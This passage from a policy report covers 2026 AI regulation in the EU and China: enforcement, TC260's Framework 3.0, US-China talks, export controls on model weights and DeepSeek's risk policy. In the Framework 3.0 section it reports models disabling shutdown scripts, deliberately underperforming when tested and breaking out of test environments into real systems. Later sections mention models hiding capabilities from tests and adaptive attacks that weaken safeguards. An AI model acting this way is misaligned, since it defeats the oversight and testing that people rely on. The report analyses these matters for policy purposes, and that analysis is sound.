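*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it is placed on the market. The New York Times therefore called the Hugging Face attack a murky area for enforcement, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

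The Commission has some good counterarguments. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, then the company's flagship, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption would not clearly cover the company's further testing of it. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, although it is debatable whether that includes a test in which the model was supposed to stay in a closed environment. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, well before release.

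If the exemption covers everything before release, the Commission could also struggle to penalise a company for guarding an unreleased model's weights badly. The Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act itself, even if the company had signed the Code.

### Staff, outside experts and complaints

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan. The New York Times later reported about 40 people in the AI safety unit. The chairs of the Code had asked for 100. If 40 people were divided among ten providers, each provider would have four, who would have to cover biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation, and read the company's reports.

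The Act partly makes up for this by letting independent experts carry out evaluations on the AI Office's behalf. The Office has put out a tender for technical help with AI safety, with separate parts for CBRN risks and for testing the safety and security of AI agents. Outside help is particularly useful for CBRN testing because few civil servants know how to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work. But the companies that can do this work often also test models for developers, so the Office will have to watch for conflicts of interest.

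The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its work adds expertise on hacking but not on weapons.

Three new channels let outsiders alert the Office, as described by 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*:

| Channel | Who can use it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
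| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Suspected breaches that fall to the AI Office |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build on a model | Failures in documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with an AI provider | Confidential reports of possible breaches |

The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful of these for model security, because engineers at a developer can see whether it limits who may copy its weights, which customers cannot see.

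### What the AI Omnibus postponed

The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI, which covers certain uses such as sorting job applications or scoring people's credit. The rules for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. From December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

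None of this delayed the duties for general-purpose models, including those with "systemic risk", a category easily confused with the delayed "high-risk" one. The set of models in the systemic-risk class may still change, because the Commission describes the threshold of 10^25 operations as "currently under review".

### Models that were already on the market

Older models have more time. The Commission's timetable, copied in Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, leads to three different starting points:

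| Placed on the EU market | Provider must comply | Commission can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | From release | From 2 August 2026 |
| From 2 August 2026 | From release | From release |

A company that released a model in June 2025 can therefore wait until August 2027 to finish its systemic-risk assessment, while a rival that released a similar model in September 2025 had to comply immediately. The delay gave companies more time to document models they had trained before the rules applied. It probably adds little risk for closed models, since companies replace most of them within two years. It matters more for open-weight models, because by August 2027 users will have had copies for at least two years.

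The rules are less clear about updates to old models. Under the guidelines, further training by the same provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that built a 2026 release on a base model from early 2025 could therefore argue that the release does not have to comply until 2027. The argument would be weak if the update made the model much more capable, but the Commission may have to answer it.

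### Is enforcement too slow?

Members of the European Parliament began complaining before the first requests went out. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, later said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology.

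In November three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if needed, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about their models, because the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations.

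The Commission replies that it is already enforcing the Act. Regnier said the rules were no longer only "on paper", and Virkkunen has said the Commission is ready to take all necessary steps. She also said some providers had not received a request in August because officials had been talking closely with them for months.

The Commission can reasonably defend its speed. It sent its first requests three weeks after gaining the power to do so, and a court might overturn a fine based on thin evidence. The criticism about verification is much harder to answer. If a company reported using 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model when it had really used 2 × 10^25, it would escape the presumption of systemic risk and might never have to test the model for weapons risks. The AI Office would have to find the error with a few dozen people, or hope that a whistleblower reported it.

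Politics may also slow enforcement. According to the New York Times, von der Leyen and the other commissioners had not decided by late September whether to regulate more firmly, because doing so could harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow.

### Have Chinese providers received requests?

The Commission has not named any Chinese provider as a recipient of its requests. Some of the companies it contacted in August are in Asia, which could mean China, Japan or South Korea. A Chinese recipient is plausible, since the requests went mainly to companies outside the AI Office's informal talks and no Chinese developer has signed the Code.

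The Act requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office expects them to have done so by now. But the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no office, staff or income in the EU. It could restrict the company's own service there, but people could still download open weights from elsewhere. For many Chinese open-weight models, the measures taken before release therefore depend more on Chinese regulators than on the Commission.

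## 2026: China's regulators turn to frontier risks and talks with Washington

Chinese officials spoke and wrote much more in 2026 about the dangers of the most capable models. President Xi Jinping warned publicly in July that people could lose control of AI, and in September TC260 published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The binding rules regulators issued that year focused on other subjects, including ethics committees and companion chatbots. Talks with the United States led to an agreement on a communication channel for AI incidents but no limits on models.

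### What version 3.0 of the framework adds

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The CAC guided the work, and its data and technology centre helped draft the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's preface says that AI has moved from "answering questions" to "performing tasks", and warns that models are starting to improve themselves, perhaps in ways that people can neither predict nor control.

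Much of the new material therefore concerns agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks themselves. The longest of the three appendices covers how to manage their risks. One danger is that an agent with a legitimate task decides that breaking into another system would help, and carries out the whole attack without anyone telling it to. TC260 warns that in severe cases this could cause a widespread security incident with no advance notice. A rule against malicious users would not prevent such an attack, because the user may have asked for something harmless.

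TC260 also warns that models may deceive the people who test them. It cites industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last example resembles the break-ins that American companies disclosed over the summer, though TC260 names no developer.

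Version 2.0 had warned that flaws in an open model could spread to other models. TC260 now adds that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot send a fix to every copy. It also criticises closed models, because their developers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly check them. Criticising both kinds suits China, whose companies release many of their best models openly.

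The new version also lists theft of model weights, now as a risk of computing infrastructure. A flaw or backdoor in chips or in the software that distributes computing work could let an attacker steal the weights, alter the model or hijack its training. Version 1.0 treated theft mainly as a loss of business secrets. The new description is more useful because it identifies systems that a developer can inspect.

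In the English text that China Daily quoted, version 2.0 named nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and warned of AI "undermining existing control regimes". Version 3.0 opens with broader principles that name no weapon. They call for research into shared guidelines on "catastrophic risks" and for prompt action against threats to human survival. These principles could cover an engineered pandemic or an AI agent that disables a power grid, so they do not show whether weapons have become a higher priority since version 2.0. The shared guidelines have not been written yet, so developers cannot test against them.

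### Warnings from the top

Shortly before the framework came out, the CAC gave its own warning about loss of control and the combination of AI with biology, Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported on 10 September. The CAC is the agency best placed to question companies about biological risks because it runs the filing procedure, but its warning does not change the filing tests.

That weekend Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six principal AI risks, including threats to the security of China's political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). He also warned that hostile use of AI could endanger "institutional and ideological security" and expose weaknesses in critical systems (Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026). He called for swiftly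 creating a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

Hacking risks seem to have changed official thinking more than biological risks have. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report from September, describes how leading models' hacking ability drew Beijing's attention beyond deepfakes and child safety. A small team of programmers in California had just said it had used AI to build a "worm", a program that spreads by itself, capable of compromising millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. Officials can more easily picture a danger to an app that most of the country uses than a novice making a pathogen.

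Xi's July speech at the World AI Conference included his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, which finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the concerns of AI safety researchers abroad. Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks" may be a sign that they do, since it could mean faults in the models themselves. But TC260's frameworks sort risks under the same two words, so Xi may have been using the regulators' standard vocabulary.

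### What became binding, and what did not

Chinese authorities issued binding AI rules in 2026. Concordia AI summarises two of them in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, published in AI Safety in China. The table lists these two alongside the year's main voluntary documents.

| Document | Date | Binding? | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review measures | 2 April | Yes | Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed |
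| Rules on companion AI | 10 April, in force 15 July | Yes | Duties for services that offer continuous emotional interaction; no virtual partners for minors |
| TC260's report on agents | Spring | No | 11 threats and eight proposed standards, six of them for the next one to two years |
| Framework 3.0 | 14 September | No | Risks, countermeasures and guidelines for developers and users |

The ethics measures, issued by MIIT and nine other institutions, are the more relevant of the two binding rules. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that exception. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. A company can pay an outside service centre for either review, but the same centre cannot do both for one project.

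The effect of this on weapons risks will depend on standards that the MIIT think tank CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan to write. The standards may cover how to assess ethics risks and what skills reviewers need. If they require reviewers to consider only bias and privacy, a committee could approve a virus-design model without considering terrorism. CAICT also launched a round of AI safety evaluations in 2026, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Such evaluations could become a common benchmark for large models, but none of the binding rules described here requires a developer to pass one.

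Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that regulators can use version 3.0 of the framework as a yardstick for companies, even though it is voluntary (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A developer that ignored its advice on agents might therefore face harder questions from officials after an accident.

Enforcement in 2026 mostly concerned labelling and content, where binding rules exist. No rule yet requires developers to test for weapons risks.

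### A general AI law is still a scholars' project

A general AI law could supply that missing duty. By spring 2026 three groups of legal scholars had proposed one, but the proposals have no official status. The drafts from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law are about 30 pages long and are meant to regulate AI comprehensively. The third, which scholars at Nanjing University released on 9 April, is only 13 pages long and leaves most details to later regulations.

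Its lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for four laws instead of one: a short basic law setting out principles, and separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector. The Nanjing draft is the first of these. It prohibits uses that harm national security or involve terrorism, and it gives developers, providers, deployers and users different duties.

It also defines high-risk activities. One category covers systems whose capacity for "social mobilization" (a term from the filing rules), large-scale dissemination or automated decision-making could cause systemic risk. A model that could guide someone through a biological attack might not fit this category, though it could count as high-risk under another, which covers activities that affect life and safety.

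Two articles in state media that April argued against passing a general law soon. One said conditions were "not ripe". The concern was that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Chen Yixin's essay, as reported by China Daily, describes technology outpacing existing laws, which is a reason to legislate sooner. Both arguments have some merit, but rigidity is less of a concern with a short law like the Nanjing draft. A basic law could require developers to test for catastrophic misuse and let regulators update the tests as models change. Without a law or a State Council regulation, ministries have limited power to impose such a duty.

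### Could filing become a frontier safety gate?

China may not need a new law to start testing for weapons risks, because TC260 could add weapons questions to the filing tests by revising one standard. Officials can act quickly, as they did with the rules on companion AI, which took about four months to go from draft to final text and another three to take effect.

Regulators are also discussing more independent checks. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, describes an assessment system that combines companies' own tests, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Under the 2024 filing document, a company could do all the testing itself.

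But filing covers only services for the public. A company might finish training a model in January, use it internally from March and open a chatbot in June. If the model broke into a hospital's network during a test in April, the filing procedure would not yet have required anyone to assess it. TC260's examples of models escaping from test environments involve this stage of development. The ethics measures could apply earlier, because a committee has to review a project before it proceeds. They may therefore be a better starting point for a frontier safety gate than filing, provided that the reviewers look for dangerous capabilities and have the expertise to find them.

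A lack of technical capacity is a bigger obstacle. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that China urgently needs to fill gaps in routine professional testing, including tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. Companies are already supposed to check for backdoors under the national standard for public AI services, so regulators may lack the means to verify compliance even with the existing standard. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is much harder. Asia Society finds that in both China and the United States, the bodies with authority over frontier models lack the specialised capacity to evaluate them.

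The filing tests also rely on questions with expected answers or refusals. If models can recognise a test and hide their capabilities, as TC260 now warns, a standard set of questions is a poor way to detect this. A model might refuse all 300 prohibited questions in the assessment but later help a user who splits the same task into harmless-looking steps.

Within a year, the CAC could therefore probably make filing a basic check on whether public chatbots refuse weapons requests. Blocking dangerous models before their developers use them internally would take longer, because it would require a clear legal basis and many more qualified testers.

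### Talks with Washington

Chinese and American experts were discussing weapons misuse before their governments agreed to talk. In February 2026, researchers from Tsinghua University met counterparts from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, in Munich. According to Tsinghua University's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), one of their main subjects was the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups. The publication includes a chapter on whether the two countries can contain such misuse. These meetings, often called "track II" talks, let experts test ideas without committing their governments. In *From Geneva*, Hass and Edelman (2026) discuss a similar series that has run for seven years, and write that both sides are concerned about AI-enabled biological and cyber risks.

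President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by a US president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). He and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks within four to eight weeks, but AI Safety in China reported that China had not confirmed this. The two governments had made little progress since 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

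Not all American supporters of the talks expected an agreement on safety. Former officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argued that Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who was more sceptical, wrote that a biological weapon made with AI could be catastrophic for both countries and that reducing the risk would eventually require cooperation. But McGuire considered China's willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments "low" (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*).

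The talks began later than Bessent had expected. BriefTea's short news summary *US and China to hold AI safety talks mid-September* reported on 5 September that the talks would focus on AI-directed cyberattacks and that Washington would propose that companies police themselves and share safety data. The summary did not mention biology. By 21 September, Chinese and US teams had discussed AI during trade consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

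Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced the same two results, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both sides:

- a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one;
- a communication channel for AI incidents.

The two governments did not agree on what to call the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had accepted the American term.

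Neither government promised to slow development, test models or protect weights. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Xi called for joint efforts against misuse and for keeping AI under human control. Earlier that month, China's foreign ministry had dismissed American AI executives' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Beijing wants an equal role when countries set AI standards, according to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026).

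The incident channel could be valuable in an accident. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, US officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But the announcements do not define "incident". A model theft might qualify, though a government whose own spies were responsible would be unlikely to report it. A failed attempt to make a pathogen with a Chinese open-weight model might also qualify, or each government might treat it as an ordinary police matter.

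Biological misuse is therefore not a named item on the official agenda, although a dialogue on "risks" leaves room for it. The two governments may find it one of the easier subjects to discuss, because a terrorist's pathogen would harm both countries and they could talk about safeguards without revealing how well they can hack each other. They would still have to decide who attends. Asia Society counts at least eight Chinese institutions with a role in AI policy, including the CAC, the industry ministry and the military, and nine American ones. No single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or the diplomacy, so even an agreement between the two presidents may be hard to turn into regular technical work.

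## October to December 2026: China moves to control exports of weights, and developers limit open release

Xi's September visit to the United States produced no limits on models, but three weeks later two Chinese ministries moved to control exports of model weights under trade law. In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, and told companies to start registering exports of those technologies at once (商务部, 2026). On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks that sets a condition for releasing the weights of its most dangerous models.

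### A draft list and a duty already in force

Of the 40 technologies on the list, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The AI entries concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries want to prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26. The public had until 15 November to comment. The bans and licence requirements take effect only with the revised catalogue.

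The registration duty took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue does. It uses the same draft list, so proposed thresholds already determine who has to register. A company must do so before it:

- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad;
- licenses a technology from China for use abroad;
- comes under the ownership or control of a foreign party, if it owns such a technology;
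- does anything else for which the commerce ministry has expressly required registration.

Registration also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The company reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. It decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. Like Biden's reporting duty, registration gives officials information without requiring a model to pass a test. But Biden's order also required companies to report how they protected their weights, which the announcement does not require.

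The commerce ministry has a firmer legal basis for controlling exports of weights than the CAC would have for a new test for weapons risks. The Foreign Trade Law lets the ministry set the export catalogue with other departments, so it does not need a general AI law. Unlike the filing procedure, export controls can also apply before a service opens to the public. If a company trained a model in January, agreed in March to license it to a foreign partner, and released a chatbot in June, the export rules would apply in March. They would not apply to a model that the company kept in China for its own use.

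### Which models the list restricts

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the draft's three tests for the core technology of large models. Meeting any one is enough:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The compute threshold is the same as in the American AI Diffusion Rule, but the parameter test makes the Chinese list broader. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model with 3 trillion parameters that used 100 billion for each token would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. That is less than a fifth of the compute threshold, but the model would still be restricted because of its parameter count.

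Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, according to 荣. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The ranking test covers efficient models that the other two would miss, and it automatically stops applying to older models once better ones push them out of the top ten. It also makes planning harder, because a rival's launch could change whether a company needs a licence.

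The draft would also prohibit exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Chinese law protects both classes of data on national security grounds. The draft would restrict exports of some agents based on their capabilities, for example if they can reliably choose among at least 200 outside tools or if at least 60 of them can work together efficiently.

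None of the three main tests measures how dangerous a model is, so a small model that designs viruses would probably meet none of them, while a very large model that is poor at biology would meet at least one. The American order's general threshold had the same problem, but the order set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. The Chinese list could cover a biology model if officials classed its training data as important, but that classification would depend on the data's sensitivity to the Chinese state rather than on what the model could help someone make.

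### Is publishing the weights an export?

The commerce ministry treats open release as a technology export but intends to approve it automatically. In the interview *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), its spokesperson promised that companies could essentially go ahead with such exports as soon as they declared them. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) gives the same account.

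The treatment of a restricted model under the draft therefore depends on how it reaches foreign users:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model abroad through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Export; automatic licence possible |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export; licence normally needed |
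| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export; automatic licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is a closed model, so the company would normally need a licence to install it on a foreign bank's computers. If Baidu published the weights, it would get a licence automatically, and the bank could then download the model without needing a licence. The Diffusion Rule had the same gap. Under the Chinese version, officials at least get notice of a release, but the form's question about who will receive the technology is of little use when anyone can download it.

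DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A six-day registration is unlikely to have delayed a launch by much. Concordia AI described the controls as "not the end of open weight" in the title of its Brief #31. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a business news report, stressed the automatic licences for future open releases.

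In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke agrees that Beijing is not cutting off its open models now, but argues that it is making clear that it can. The second point matters more for safety, because once open release needs a licence, even an automatic one, the ministry could start examining applications one by one without first establishing that publication is an export. Foreign start-ups and research institutes that depend on Chinese models would have little warning of such a change.

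### Hacking tools and pathogens

The draft addresses cyber risks more directly. It would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson warned that non-state groups could use malicious-code tools against critical infrastructure, military industry and government systems. The distinction makes sense, because defenders need to find vulnerabilities as much as attackers do but have much less use for software that generates new malware.

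These categories are harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A good programming model can write malicious code if its safeguards fail, even though its developer did not build it for that purpose. If officials read the ban broadly, it could cover most of China's leading models, and the promise of automatic licences for open release would mean little. Officials probably have specialised tools in mind, so a developer that published a model fine-tuned for attacks would be in a much weaker position than one that published an ordinary coding assistant.

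The ministries also propose to prohibit exports of certain technologies involving pathogenic microorganisms, which the spokesperson justified as a way to protect human health and biosecurity. This entry is in the biomedical part of the list, not the AI part, and none of the AI entries that the ministry or 荣 describes covers help with a biological or chemical weapon. Officials might argue that a model trained to modify viruses contains pathogen technology, but it would be much harder to argue this about a general chatbot that could explain the same work.

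The ban could also obstruct legitimate research. The draft offers automatic licences in public health emergencies and for some joint research, but only for restricted technologies. A Chinese laboratory might therefore be unable to share a prohibited technique with foreign partners even during an outbreak.

### Why Beijing still backs open models

China has strong economic reasons to keep weights open. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes the policy as partly a hedge against American restrictions on computing exports. A country with less computing power can still spread its technology widely if others run its models on their own machines. Thorbecke also notes that start-ups and research institutions abroad have adopted Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to Silicon Valley's.

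The security concerns predate the October announcement. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, cites reports that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by July to discuss controls on both closed and open models. The ideas included simple licences for weaker models and much closer monitoring of stronger ones. The October draft still treated models differently by capability but applied the mildest possible procedure to open release.

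In July, Moonshot published the weights of a model that had beaten every rival in a blind test of web design code. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?*, Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, writes that he thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with control. He disagrees with observers who took Xi's speech at the World AI Conference that month as a full endorsement of open weights. Xi's phrase about "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 plan, before the current language models existed.

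The October draft supports Webster's reading, because it both promotes open release and creates a way to restrict it. It also suggests that commercial control matters at least as much as safety. 荣 connects the new rules with Manus, an AI agent developed in China whose company moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. A rule aimed at such deals naturally focuses much more on who owns a technology than on what a stranger could do with a downloaded copy.

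Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once weights are public, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. For an open Chinese model, the obvious one is just before publication, and granting licences automatically gives up the chance to control the weights at that point.

### Moonshot tries to remove hacking skills

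Some Chinese developers have set limits of their own. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It tried to keep the model's general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

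Removing the data may not remove the model's hacking skill, because hacking also depends on the general programming ability that the company wanted to keep. Users with the weights can then train the model on the missing material.

Moonshot's aim still allows dangerous releases. If the best closed model scored 95% on a hacking test and the best open one 50%, a new open model scoring 94% would not extend the absolute frontier, but it would give everyone abilities that had been available only through services with filters and account checks. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders because more organisations can inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This argument is reasonable for hacking risks but, like the American plan for early access, does not apply to pathogens.

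Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, well above the draft's threshold. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates the public release of its weights to 4 November, less than three weeks after the registration duty began. Moonshot is unlikely to have removed the data because of the announcement, since it must have prepared the training data well before October.

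Z.ai took a different approach with its GLM-5.3 model. In September, Concordia AI reported a staged release, and the weights were available to download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Staging gives a developer time to see how people misuse a model before releasing the weights, but this helps only if the developer is willing to withhold them.

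### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

These measures mostly address hacking, but DeepSeek's policy also includes chemical and biological risks among its four systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice also has four: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Its CBRN category covers radiological and nuclear weapons as well as the chemical and biological risks in DeepSeek's policy.

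DeepSeek tests its models without service-level safeguards, such as filters that run on its servers. This is the right starting point for a company that publishes weights, because people who download a model do not get those filters. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 dangerous chemistry questions and a server filter blocks 57 of the answers. A test of the service would find three dangerous answers, but a user with the weights could get all 60. Trained refusals could still hide some of the model's ability, so testers also need a version without them, as under the EU Code.

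The policy then sorts models into three levels, L1 to L3, by comparing them with reference models. This makes danger easier to measure, because testers can find out whether a new model performs much better than one people already use, even though nobody knows exactly which score on a virology test means that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. Researchers at Alibaba's research institute had similarly proposed in 2025 judging open models by the danger they add.

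If a company may release a model that scores five points higher than its reference model, and each release becomes the next reference, four releases could raise the accepted score from 40% to 60% in small steps. A fixed reference would prevent this. But the company would have to explain why it kept an old standard while its competitors published stronger models, and it would face the most commercial pressure when the standard mattered most.

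DeepSeek also requires committee approval and attaches a condition to publishing the weights of an L3 model, so even the highest level does not ban open release outright. A company that relaxes a condition on a hosted service can tighten it again if something goes wrong, but it cannot recall published weights. Its evidence for publishing them therefore has to cover people who will retrain the model and combine it with tools that do not exist yet. A committee is most useful for this decision if its members can refuse a launch without risking their jobs.

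### Can company policies stand in for a law?

DeepSeek's policy fills a gap in Chinese regulation. A developer can pass the filing tests without asking its model about pathogens, and the October draft would license an open release without any assessment of weapons risks. A company can also revise its tests as soon as researchers find better ones, whereas the national standard took about a year to go from draft to final text.

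Open weights make part of such a policy unusually easy to check, because any laboratory can download the model, repeat the tests and compare its results with the company's. If DeepSeek rated a model L1 and independent testers found that it gave far more help with nerve agents than the reference models, they could publish the evidence. But the model would already have been released, so the evidence could influence only the next one. Outsiders also cannot see models that the company uses only internally, or how its committee weighed unfavourable results.

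Enforcement is weaker still, because no binding Chinese rule requires a developer to have such a policy or follow it. California, by contrast, can fine large developers that violate their own frameworks. If DeepSeek offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it could also use the policy as part of its evidence that it complies with the AI Act. European officials might then have more power than Chinese officials to check DeepSeek's promises.

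A voluntary policy also binds only the company that writes it. If DeepSeek held back an L3 model and a competitor published an equally capable one, attackers would use the competitor's and DeepSeek would lose customers. Careful companies therefore have a reason to want a common minimum standard. The commerce ministry could create one fairly easily by requiring a report of biological and chemical tests before granting automatic licences for open release. It would need specialists to help judge those reports, since officials who handle trade licences can't tell whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work.

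## What safety tests show about models released under these rules

Concordia AI released an outside assessment of a DeepSeek model a week before the company published its policy on systemic risks. That assessment and several government tests give some idea of whether the differences in law show up in the models. Chinese open-weight models trail the best American ones at hacking but come much closer in scientific knowledge, and the Chinese model that US officials assessed in most depth answered sensitive biology questions more often than its American rivals. It is much harder to show that the law caused these differences.

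### DeepSeek pays for an outside test

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned it but agreed the fee in advance and had no right to review, change or veto the findings. This is much better than China's filing tests, in which companies write and mark their own questions, although an assessor hoping for repeat business still has some reason to be lenient.

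The testers compared DeepSeek's model with its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was less capable than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. But it scored above baselines set by experts or other people on some biology benchmarks, and it may help users solve laboratory problems and interpret DNA and protein sequences. It showed extensive knowledge of chemistry but did not lead in advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds.

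Whether this is reassuring depends on the comparison. DeepSeek's policy is to grade models against reference models, and by that standard a model weaker than Kimi K3 adds little danger. But the same model could still be a considerable help to someone who would otherwise have no AI.

The results for safeguards were worse. When testers adapted their attacks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding guardrails around the model improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points. For example, a hypothetical model that scored 90 in ordinary use might fall to 40 under attack and recover to 70 with guardrails. The hosted service would then score 70 under attack, while a copy of the weights run without guardrails would score 40.

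Concordia AI tested the model through a programming interface and did not retrain it or remove its trained refusals. It checked its records for refusals that might have lowered the capability scores, but the tests could still have missed some of the model's abilities. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to a version with few or no safeguards.

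### How far behind are Chinese models?

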